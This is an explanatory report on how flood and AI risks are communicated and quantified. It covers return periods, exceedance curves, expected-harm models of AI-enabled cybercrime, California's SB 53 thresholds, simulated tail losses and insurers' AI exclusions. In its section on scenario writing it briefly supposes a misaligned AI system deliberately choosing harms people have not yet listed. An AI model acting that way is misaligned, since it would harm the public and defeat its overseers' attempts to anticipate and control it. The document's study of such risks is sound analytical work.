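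The date of the last flood should make no difference to how likely people think another is, but students who saw return periods rated a flood as more likely when ten years had passed without one, as if it were due. Students who saw only letters made the opposite mistake and rated a flood as more likely after a recent one. The date had the least effect on students who saw percentages. A second experiment with 803 people online found the same pattern, with larger errors among those who saw return periods or letters.

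People who saw percentages also overestimated the risk least, and they were nearly as concerned about the creek's residents as the other participants were. This is good evidence for the US Geological Survey's preference for "1-percent annual exceedance probability" over "100-year flood".

Long return periods may also make people less inclined to act. Stone (2003) cites a 1996 experiment by Weinstein, Kolb and Goldstein, who told some people the expected time between events as well as the size of the risk. When that time was long, the people who were told it felt less need to act.

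### One year or thirty

A 1% annual chance and a 26% chance over 30 years describe the same risk. In two studies, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (*The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, 2006) found that people perceived more danger from flooding when the information covered a longer period, such as 30 years, than when it covered one year.

Bell and Tobin (2007), in *Efficient and Effective?*, asked residents of a flood-prone community about four descriptions of the same flood: a 100-year flood, a 1% chance in any year, a 26% chance in 30 years, and a map. How well people understood a description did not match how far it persuaded them that they needed protection. The study, which Bell and Tobin called preliminary, also found potential problems with the 26% description. Dobson, of the University of Bristol, reports that members of the public found it harder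 to tell levels of flood risk apart on maps than in graphs or tables.

Some practitioners nevertheless favour longer periods for the public. Polatel (2026), an engineer with the US Army Corps of Engineers, would keep return periods for designing levees and drains but tell households that they have "about a 1 in 4 chance of flooding during a 30-year mortgage". The paper gives reasons for this wording but reports no new test of it. A 30-year figure suits someone with a 30-year mortgage, but for other risks the choice of period can make the same danger look small or large. A disaster with a 0.1% annual chance has a 3% chance over 30 years and a 10% chance over a century. Readers can compare two risks only if both figures cover the same period.

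People may also find very small probabilities hard to believe. In *Presenting uncertainty in health risk assessment* (1995), which reports three studies with 180 to 272 people each, participants seemed to find a risk estimate of 1 in a million less credible than one of 1 in 1,000. If other studies confirm this, readers will be most sceptical about the far end of an exceedance curve, where the largest losses are.

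### Decisions at a bus stop

In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), Fernandes, Walls and colleagues asked 408 people, recruited online, to decide up to 40 times each when to arrive at a stop to catch a bus. Participants earned coins for every extra minute at home or at an event, and for time at their destination, and lost coins for every minute they waited at the stop. They received a cash bonus based on their total.

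Each participant used one of ten displays. One gave only the most likely arrival time, three gave a sentence with a single probability, and the others were an interval plot, a density plot, a combination of the two, an exceedance curve and two quantile dot plots. A quantile dot plot replaces the smooth curve of a density plot with a fixed number of dots, each representing an equal share of the probability, such as 2% each for 50 dots. In an earlier comprehension test, Kay and colleagues (*When(ish) is My Bus?*, 2016) found that people's probability estimates varied slightly less with quantile dot plots than with density plots.

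Fernandes and colleagues scored each decision by its expected payoff as a share of the highest expected payoff possible, so a bad decision could not score well just because of when the bus happened to arrive. People who saw the 50-dot plot reached 97% of the maximum, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only the most likely time. Their decisions were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, 4 points less than in the other group.

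The exceedance curve did nearly as well as the 50 dots, although earlier researchers had suggested that the public would find such curves difficult. It also did better than the interval and density plots, which many people consider simpler.

The three sentences resemble VaR, because each gave a single quantile. Each stated a time and the chance (60%, 85% or 99%) that the bus would arrive then or later. The 60% and 99% versions worked nearly as well as a 20-dot plot. People who used the 85% version did little better than those given no information about uncertainty, and they hardly improved with practice. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that no single probability can suit every balance of costs, and they do not expect 60% or 99% to work well in every setting. A VaR figure has the same weakness when whoever chooses its level does not know what decision the reader faces.

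These results may not carry over to catastrophes. Participants saw the outcome of every decision, and in the best conditions their average score rose by about 5 percentage points over the 40 rounds. An insurer sees 200-year losses too rarely to practise on them. Dot plots are also poorly suited to rare events. For the insurer in the opening example, a 50-dot plot would have 45 dots at zero and five at $10 million, leaving out the larger losses that make up 92% of the expected loss. The plot would need 1,000 dots to show the $10,000 million loss as one dot.

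Other experiments also show that the format people read most accurately does not always lead to the best decisions. Edwards and colleagues found that exceedance curves gave the most accurate probability estimates, but box plots and error bars led to the best choices in a simple decision task. That task did not require people to weigh probabilities against the size of the outcomes, so it is weak evidence about decisions on rare, large losses.

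In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, people understood all the displays well but responded differently to a set of separate forecasts than to one combined forecast, apparently because of outliers in the set. Yang and colleagues conclude that decision-makers need to see both. Readers shown every curve in Kaplan and Garrick's family of risk curves may similarly react mainly to the most extreme one, but showing only the average would hide how much the curves disagree.

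### Trained readers

Training seems to help less than one might expect. According to EFSA, Ibrekk and Morgan obtained similar results from engineers and a non-technical audience, and a "rusty" knowledge of statistics did not improve performance. Edwards and colleagues also found that neither a background in statistics nor familiarity with a display made people more accurate. Padilla, Kay and Hullman write in *Uncertainty Visualization* (2020) that even the most conventional displays of uncertainty are very hard for both novices and experts.

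Two papers suggest limits to professionals' understanding of the risks they work with. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* cites research on expert operators in American aviation, who knew that weather forecasts were uncertain but misjudged the probabilities and did not allow for them properly in their decisions. *Flash flood knowledge and uncertainty communication in warnings* (2026), an Australian survey of 1,235 people, tested the hypothesis that emergency managers would know more about flash floods than the public did, and the results only partly supported it. Neither paper reports tests of actuaries or bank risk managers, who work with loss curves regularly and may read them better.

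None of these experiments presented the same risk as a mean, as a VaR or ES figure, and as a full curve, and then compared people's decisions. None tested an F-N curve or any other exceedance curve for an extreme risk to society. *The decision uncertainty toolkit*, published in 2025 for public health crises, proposes related displays, such as a density plot with shading where an outcome passes a critical threshold, but the proposal is not evidence that officials decide better with them.

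An experiment could fill this gap by using the scoring method from the bus experiment. For example, participants could decide whether the insurer in the opening example should pay $8 million a year for reinsurance of everything above $100 million. That cover pays out $9.9 million a year on average, so the insurer should buy it if it compares the price with the average payout. Participants could work this out from the full curve, or from the 99.5% VaR and ES together, but not from the mean or the VaR alone. The experiment could measure how many underwriters or officials choose correctly with each format, and how many do so when the losses are deaths.

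## What AI risk studies report: single probabilities and expected harm, 2024 to 2026

Most studies that put numbers on harm from AI report either the probability of one bad outcome, such as a catastrophe within five years, or expected harm. Expected harm is the mean loss. For each scenario, the modeller multiplies the frequency of attempts by their probability of success and the damage from each success, then adds the results. A full exceedance curve would give both figures, and an early paper on limits for AI risk allowed for such a curve.

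### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) applied the idea, already used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. AI companies were then setting capability thresholds instead, which meant committing to extra safeguards once a model could do something specific, such as give useful help with a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well their targets defend themselves.

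Under Koessler and colleagues' definition, a threshold can be a single pair of likelihood and severity values, such as an expected value, or several pairs, such as a probability distribution. They found that regulators who limit deaths mostly use several pairs, as in the F-N limit lines. In their own example for AI, which uses one pair, the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. This limits how far an exceedance curve may rise at one size of loss but not at others.

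Koessler and colleagues advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk were still unreliable. They also warned that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Other industries offered no obvious limit to copy. In a survey they cite, the yearly frequency that regulators accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

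A limit also has to state what it covers. American regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast, but later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Adding limits in this way works for expected casualties but not for quantiles.

### Expected harm as a common unit

By 2026 some researchers had chosen expected harm, the mean, as their measure of risk. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) used it in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to compare the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They found that for cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no threshold. Expected harm gave them a common unit for all three companies.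 It also let them compare ways of releasing the same model, which can do more harm if anyone can download it than if only vetted customers can use it.

For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year (N), the probability of success (P) and the harm per success (h). They do this with and without AI and add up the differences:

harm added by AI = s × Σ (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀)

The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. The factor s describes how easily attackers can reach the model, and equals 1 when the company sells access to the public.

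For Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, the formula gives $67.9 billion a year of added harm under public access, on top of about $500 billion a year of cybercrime without AI. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, Anthropic would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. These figures are illustrative, because Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves. The $500 billion baseline has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the added harm is proportional to it. The estimate also leaves out the help AI gives defenders. If that help cancelled 75% of the added harm from phishing and other common crime, the total added harm would fall to $30.7 billion.

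Under the threshold Anterola and colleagues propose, a company would have to add safeguards once its model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six out of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two out of ten. These dollar estimates of harm explain why the ability matters, but the threshold does not depend on them.

They use the same formula for biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but found too little evidence to calculate a figure. For AI systems that automate AI research, they measure the rate of progress instead of harm, because faster research could worsen many risks without leading to any particular one.

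Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, also start from the mean. CENTRY is a proposed method for monitoring an AI system while people are using it. They define its risk as

R = ∫ L(ω) p(ω) dω

where ω is a possible outcome, L(ω) the harm it does and p(ω) its probability density. Their reason is that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes risk as a combination of likelihood and magnitude, and in a mean an outcome counts for more if it is likelier or more harmful. The mean also suits their design. They divide the risk approximately among a system's data, hardware and models, give each part a budget, and require the total to stay within the combined budget.

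NIST's description does not require the combination to be a product, and Kaplan and Garrick objected in 1981 to defining risk that way. Under a budget of $1 million a year, a system certain to do $1 million of damage passes, and so does one with a one-in-a-million chance of doing $1 trillion. Banerjee and Raju also assume that the mean is finite. That is safe if harm has an upper limit, but for losses as heavy-tailed as those from wars and epidemics, the mean depends mostly on events nobody has observed.

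### SaferAI's six-step method

The most detailed attempt to estimate expected harm from AI comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, which published its method and a set of cyber models in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose a few scenarios to represent the whole range of risk, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
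2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

The cyber models have four main quantities:

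expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

An attack usually has several stages, and its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of succeeding at each stage, given success in the earlier ones.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They cover attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, including ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and sabotage of infrastructure. The estimates without AI come from incident reports, police and industry data, and one expert reviewer per model. To test this kind of review, SaferAI secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario and told the reviewer only that some values might be false. He objected to all three.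 For one, he suggested 60%, closer to the original 50% than to the false 85%. This shows that a reviewer can catch large errors, but the test covered only one person and one scenario.

The team used two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, to estimate the effect of AI. Experts assumed that a given task was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve, then estimated quantities such as how often criminals with that model would get into a company's network. For each quantity, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers as a group and revised them.

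Human experts did this for only one of the nine models, on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized companies, because it took so much work. That model required about 50 estimates from each expert. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other eight models, the team had the AI system Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the roles of five different experts.

### Results of the nine cyber models

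In seven of the nine scenarios, AI with October 2025 capabilities raised expected damage compared with no AI. Phishing had the largest proportional increase. A model that could solve every task in both sets of tests would raise expected damage further. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more likely to succeed or more costly.

The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where expected damage fell. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. The other was a side effect of how they stated their uncertainty. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the method uses a distribution with the mean

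(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the most likely damage is $1 million. With a range from 0 to $20 million, the mean is $4 million, but with a range from 0 to $2 million it is $1 million. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the estimates without AI. Expected damage could therefore fall even if the most likely value stayed the same, because the simulated experts had left out the high values.

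On the model that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The human results were so skewed that the mean lay above the 75th percentile, so reporting only the median would have hidden much of the estimated risk.

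The human experts differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as would be reasonable. The correlation averaged 0.38, but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions. It treats them as a starting point for other experts to correct, because a phrase like "significant risk" is harder to correct than a number. The figures for "current" AI are also out of date. The best model in that setting solved 55% of Cybench, while Anterola and colleagues reported a best score of about 93% in July 2026.

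### Expected damage and actual damage

SaferAI's simulation produces thousands of estimates of expected annual damage, though a chart of them looks like a loss distribution. Each run picks one expert, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies these values to get the mean annual damage if they were correct. The simulation never models a year in which attacks succeed or fail by chance, so the spread of its results reflects parameter uncertainty but not outcome variability.

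Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion, and that everyone knows both numbers exactly. Expected damage is then exactly $1 billion a year, and the chart would show a single spike at that value. But actual damage would be zero in 99% of years and $100 billion in the other 1%.

Now suppose the experts think the probability is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. Expected damage is then either $0.2 billion or $1.8 billion a year, but the overall chance of an attack next year is still 1%.

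| Amount | Chance that expected damage is larger | Chance that next year's damage is larger |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | 100% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 50% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0 | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0 | 1% |

A reader who mistakes the middle column for an exceedance curve will think that a loss of more than $1 billion is 50 times as likely as it is, and that a loss of more than $10 billion is impossible. An insurer who made this mistake would charge far too much for cover against the smaller loss and nothing for cover against the larger one.

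The mistake matters much less for common crimes. If an average of a million frauds succeed each year, independently of each other, and each costs $1,000, the total will be within about 0.2% of $1 billion in 19 years out of 20. The distribution of expected damage is then nearly the same as the distribution of actual damage. Among SaferAI's nine scenarios, phishing is closest to this case, and sabotage of a large infrastructure site is probably closest to the $100 billion attack.

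SaferAI's own descriptions mix actual and expected damage. In the abstract of the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues promise estimates of the probability that annual cyber damage exceeds a given amount. Their introduction gives a more accurate example, in which they are 90% confident that *expected* annual damage exceeds $1 billion. They state that all the randomness in the simulation comes from uncertainty about parameters. They left out a second simulation inside the first, which would draw actual outcomes for each set of parameters, to keep the method simple, but they list it as a possible extension.

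Adding the second simulation would change the spread of the results but not their mean. The mean may also be too low. Murray and colleagues write that their method probably understates total risk when losses have fat tails, because they ask experts about the average rather than the full range of cases. Suppose that out of 1,000 successful attacks, 999 cost $1 million and one costs $10 billion. The average is $11 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will say $1 million. Widening the range to $3 million would hardly help. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the tail separately. In the cyber report, they add that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount to an expected level of harm.

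The models also leave out most links between quantities, which can lower the mean as well. If attacks become more likely to succeed, more criminals will probably attempt them. Suppose two cases are equally likely: 10 attempts with a 1% chance of success each, or 30 attempts with a 3% chance each. The average number of successes is 0.5. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of success gives 20 × 2% = 0.4, which is a fifth too low.

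### Single probabilities from expert surveys

Other studies collect experts' direct estimates of the probability of a catastrophe. In one Delphi study, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Each estimate is one point on an exceedance curve, at the size of harm that counts as a catastrophe. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year if the chance stays the same each year.

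The separate figures do not show the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 would happen together or not at all, it is 10%. The risks may also overlap, so a single disaster would count under several of them.

A survey can produce an exceedance curve if it asks about several levels of severity. For example, experts might divide the possible death tolls from the worst incident of the next five years into bands and give each band a probability. A running total of these probabilities, starting from the most severe band, gives the curve.

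| Deaths in the worst incident | Probability of this band | Probability of this band or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 75% | 100% |
| 100 to 9,999 | 15% | 25% |
| 10,000 to 999,999 | 8% | 10% |
| 1 million or more | 2% | 2% |

If "catastrophe" means 10,000 deaths or more, a report that gave only the 10% probability of catastrophe would omit the 2% probability of a million deaths or more. Another risk could have the same 10% probability of catastrophe but almost no chance of a million deaths. Every band has to measure the same thing, either deaths in the worst single incident or total deaths over the period. The analyst should also average the experts' probabilities for each band instead of taking the median, because the medians may not add up to 100%.

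### Single-incident limits in California's SB 53

SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk by the size of a single incident, which must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. These thresholds mark two sizes on an occurrence curve, which shows the chance that the year's largest incident exceeds each size. The law does not set an acceptable probability for either. According to Anterola and colleagues, it penalises a developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, not for breaching a limit that applies to all companies.

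An annual total can exceed $1 billion without any incident of the kind the law describes. Three attacks that each destroy $400 million of property do $1.2 billion of damage in a year, but none of them reaches the limit. Expected harm is an even weaker guide to the chance of such an incident. The $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues calculated for Mythos Preview could come from 67.9 million frauds of $1,000 each, in which case the chance of a $1 billion incident would be zero, or from a single possible attack with a 6.79% annual chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, in which case it would be 6.79%.

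Anterola and colleagues compare their annual figure with the law's $1 billion only to give a sense of scale, and they note that most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes. About 73% of it is phishing, email fraud and common malware. Their figure also includes spending on defence, while the law counts damage to property. To estimate how often an incident would meet the law's definition, a modeller would need the distribution of harm per incident, which expected harm doesn't provide. The modeller would also need to know how often the same incident passes both the casualty and property limits. If the annual chance of passing the limit is 2% for casualties and 3% for property, the chance of passing at least one could be anywhere from 3% to 5%.

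### Why many models may give lower bounds

A model covers only the scenarios its makers include, even if it has the right output. SaferAI's categories of attackers, targets and attacks allow 560 combinations, and the team modelled nine scenarios. It chose mainly familiar types of attack and left out wholly new ones. It expects new types to be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, but there is no record of such attacks on which to base that judgement.

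In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop with 22 experts in risk modelling, AI safety and cybersecurity. One concern at the workshop was that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only part of the possible harm. Jackson and colleagues consider such estimates useful for finding the most important routes to harm and for comparing safeguards. Two models can give different estimates of the damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order. They consider the estimates less suitable for setting thresholds or showing that a system is safe, because those tasks require an upper bound or a worst case.

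A total can be too high even when the model leaves out scenarios. If a model covers 40% of the true harm but overstates that part threefold, its total will be 20% too high. Anterola and colleagues describe their figure as an upper bound in one respect, because it ignores AI's help to defenders. Nobody can yet compare forecasts with losses to find out whether the totals are too high or too low, because the catastrophes have not happened and records of smaller incidents rarely show what part AI played. An estimate that is a lower bound can show that a system exceeds a risk threshold, but not that it is below one.

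## First uses of tail measures for AI losses: simulation and insurance, 2025 and 2026

In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, published ten months before SaferAI's cyber models, Perrier (2025) calculated value-at-risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) for an imaginary business that uses AI. The simulation includes no catastrophe, but it shows how AI could lower both the mean loss and VaR while increasing losses on the worst days.

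### A simulated delivery business

Each day the business forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Perrier compares three versions of it: one without AI, one with AI-driven robots in the warehouse, and one with AI in all three stages. The simulation draws a result for each stage from these distributions:

| Stage | Without AI | With AI, on most days | With AI, when it fails |
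|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error (percent) | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 15 | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 10 | Lognormal, mean 3.7 |
| Picking time | Gamma, mean 10 | Gamma, mean 8 | Pareto |
| Delivery time | Lognormal, mean 3.1 | Lognormal, mean 2.4 | Weibull |

AI does better on most days but has about a 2% chance of failing each day, in forecasting and in picking. No records of such failures exist, so Perrier borrows "lookalike" distributions from similar processes, such as older warehouse machinery, and gives them a heavier tail.

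The first simulation links the stages with a Gaussian copula. It draws three correlated values from a normal distribution, converts each to its percentile, and takes the value at that percentile in the stage's own distribution. A bad forecast therefore tends to come with slow picking. The day's total adds the three results, so it mixes percentages with times, and a negative forecast error cancels a delay. Only comparisons between totals therefore mean much.

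| Copula version | Mean | Chance that the total exceeds 30 | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.97 | 17% | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| AI in picking only | 10.86 | 11% | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| AI in all stages | 11.83 | 5% | 30.58 | 63.09 |

Compared with no AI, using AI in all stages lowers the mean by 9% and VaR by 29%, but raises ES by 25%.

### How VaR and ES come to disagree

A smaller example has the same pattern. Over 100 days, an old process costs 10 a day on 90 days and 40 a day on the other ten. A new process costs 8 a day on 88 days, 25 a day on ten days and 100 on each of the two days when it fails.

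| | Mean | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old process | 13.0 | 40 | 40 |
| New process | 11.5 | 25 | 55 |

The failures happen on 2% of days, so they lie beyond the 95% VaR, which reflects only the ordinary bad days. They make up two of the five days that ES averages. A 99% VaR would have reflected the failures, and so would a 95% VaR if they happened on 6% of days.

In Perrier's simulation, VaR falls mainly because the AI forecaster's ordinary errors are a third smaller. With AI in all stages and no failures, the mean would be about 8 + 2.4 = 10.4. The reported mean is 1.4 higher, so failures add about 1.4 a day on average. Nearly all of that falls in the worst 5% of days, so it raises ES by about 1.4/0.05 = 28. Without failures, ES would be roughly 35.

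The increase in ES must come mostly from delivery failures or from a few huge draws from the Pareto distribution. The forecasting failures, which Perrier describes as large, cannot be the cause, because they average 3.7, while an ordinary error with a standard deviation of 10 has an average size of about 8. Picking failures probably contribute little, because the business that uses AI only in picking has the same 2% chance of them and its figures are close to what the model would give without them. Perrier does not give the parameters of either distribution, so a reader cannot tell whether the assumed failures are plausible. The ES of 63.09 follows from these assumptions and is not evidence about real AI systems.

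The choice of copula also affects the tail. If two stages have a correlation of 0.5 and one has its worst day in 20, a Gaussian copula gives the other a 24% chance of having such a day too. For the worst day in 1,000, the chance is only about 5%. The link between stages therefore weakens in the extreme tail, where a shared AI fault might make it stronger. Perrier mentions other copulas, such as the t-copula, that keep more of the link there.

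### The Markov-chain version

Perrier also simulated the business with a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to each state depends only on the current one. A stage can be working, in minor failure or in major failure, and each state has its own random cost. In the simulation, AI makes minor failures less likely but adds a small chance of going straight from working to major failure.

| Markov version | Mean | Chance that the total exceeds 100 | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
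|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 39.57 | 4% | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| AI in picking only | 40.36 | 6% | 127.64 | 165.64 |
| AI in all stages | 43.94 | 11% | 166.60 | 210.77 |

Here, using AI in all stages makes every measure worse. The mean rises by 11%, VaR by 82% and ES by 62%. VaR rises this time because very costly days are common enough to affect it.

Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the mean cost and makes the tail heavier. The tables support this only in part. AI lowers the mean in the copula model but raises it in the Markov model of the same business, and only data could settle whether it rises or falls in practice. In the copula model, expected shortfall falls when only picking uses AI.

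Perrier proposes refitting the distributions as records accumulate. That would work quickly for ordinary days but slowly for failures. Estimating a tail index with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, which would take 5,000 days, or almost 14 years, at a 2% chance of failure each day. Few AI systems will stay in use unchanged for that long. Perrier also suggests asking a language model to invent plausible outcomes and checking the distributions against them, but the invented outcomes would be guesses too.

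In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Perrier offers a theoretical reason to expect heavy tails. The loss is zero while some quantity a, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks, stays below a critical level c, and jumps once a passes it. In the worked example, the loss grows in proportion to (a − c)^k. If a has a power-law tail with index b, the loss has one with index b/k. If a is normally distributed, the loss has no power-law tail, so the heavy tail in this example has to be assumed for a. If the loss is instead largest just past the threshold, in proportion to (a − c)^(−k), it has a power-law tail with index 1/k even when a is normal. Perrier has no data to show that either case describes a real AI system.

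### Writing scenarios for events nobody has listed

A simulation like Perrier's can include only the failures its author thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to add more. They base it on an exercise in which the US government's terrorism insurance programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One example is a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta. The scenario is specific enough for insurers to look up which nearby buildings and workers they cover.

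Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters would then estimate the frequency and average cost of such an event. An agency would add the result to a running total, publish it and ask for the next story. The two groups would be independent so that underwriters can give a vivid but far-fetched story a very low frequency. A detailed story can also show where somebody could have prevented the disaster.

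Their mathematics starts with the frequency and severity model that banks used for operational risk. If events of type k happen λₖ times a year and cost mₖ on average, they add λₖmₖ to the expected annual loss. An analyst who does not write scenarios notices only a fraction πₖ of this risk. Compared with the estimate from the full procedure, the analyst's figure is too low by

Σ (1 − πₖ) λₖ mₖ

For example, one imagined event might have a 1% annual chance and a mean loss of $100 billion, and another a 0.1% chance and a mean loss of $2,000 billion. Together they add $3 billion to the expected annual loss. An analyst who notices only a quarter of each misses $2.25 billion of that. Carpenter and colleagues also show that this analyst underestimates the variance, and that scenario writing helps most in the early rounds if other analysts gradually notice the same dangers. The agency should stop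 when another round would cost more than it is likely to add.

The formula compares two estimates and does not measure how far either is from the true loss. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' estimates of losses, but assume that these errors average zero. If the true expected loss from an event is $1 billion a year and the underwriters estimate $5 billion, leaving the event out would give a more accurate total. Carpenter and colleagues consider that anxiety could inflate estimates, and rely on sceptical underwriters to correct this. No one knows whether underwriters can do so for AI, because there are no outcomes to check their estimates against.

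Other assumptions matter more for the tail. One is that events arrive independently at a constant rate, although Carpenter and colleagues accept that attacks may cluster and that damage to power grids and transport may spread to financial markets. They also note that a misaligned AI system might choose harms that people have not yet listed, and suggest keeping some scenarios secret. Their proofs use the moment-generating function, the average of e^(sZ), where Z is the loss from one event. For power-law losses, this function is infinite when s is positive. The formula for the mean needs only a finite mean, but the result on variance fails for power laws with a tail index of 2 or less. Many estimates for earthquakes, wars and cyberattacks are in that range.

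The procedure's final estimate is frequency times average loss, which is expected harm again. To produce an exceedance curve, the underwriters would have to give a range of losses for each scenario, with probabilities. The combined rate of events that cost more than x would then be

r(x) = Σ λₖ × P(Zₖ > x)

where Zₖ is the loss from one event of type k. The chance that the year's largest loss exceeds x would be 1 − e^(−r(x)), as in a catastrophe model. Take a scenario with a rate of 2% a year that costs either $1 billion or $10 billion with equal probability, and another with a rate of 0.1% that costs $100 billion nine times out of ten and $1,000 billion otherwise. The present method would report an expected loss of $0.3 billion a year. The curve would also give a 1.1% chance of losing more than $5 billion, 0.1% for more than $50 billion and 0.01% for more than $500 billion. It would still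 cover only the listed scenarios, so the agency would need a further allowance for the rest, like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurers have a direct financial reason to estimate large AI losses, but many have responded by excluding them. Since January 1, 2026, American insurers have been able to add three standard exclusions for generative AI, written by Verisk's subsidiary ISO. The broadest removes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from general liability policies, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). Another excludes only harms such as defamation, and the third excludes injury and damage from products and completed work. In July a lawyer told Jergler that more insurers were applying to use the exclusions, but that it was too early to know how many would. By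 November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply evidence for pricing AI risk, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it.

Some insurers sell cover for AI losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 products. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. The newer firms Armilla and AIUC sell AI liability policies of up to $25 million and $50 million respectively. Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats with 26 products, older types of policy and exclusions. Of the public positions they found, 53% were in favour of cover, 28% were silent or unclear and 20% were exclusions.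 They relied partly on marketing material, so the contracts probably cover less.

Silent policies make it hard for an insurer to add up its exposure, because it may not know which of them would pay. Allianz Commercial has warned that confirmed AI claims understate exposure because losses are hidden in cyber, directors' and other liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report that found no clear standard in the market. Broad exclusions may not end the confusion. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, thinks they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what they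 cover. *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class* (Swift, 2026) reports that existing products will probably absorb a few large AI losses before AI becomes a separate class of insurance.

### Many AI losses at once

Insurers worry most about a fault in one widely used AI model that causes claims from thousands of customers at once. Leung and colleagues judge that this risk fails three of their six tests of insurability, because the losses are not independent, have no clear maximum and are hard to cover at a price both sides would accept. They found no public product that covers these combined losses. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company, but could not readily price an AI provider's mistake that affects many companies.

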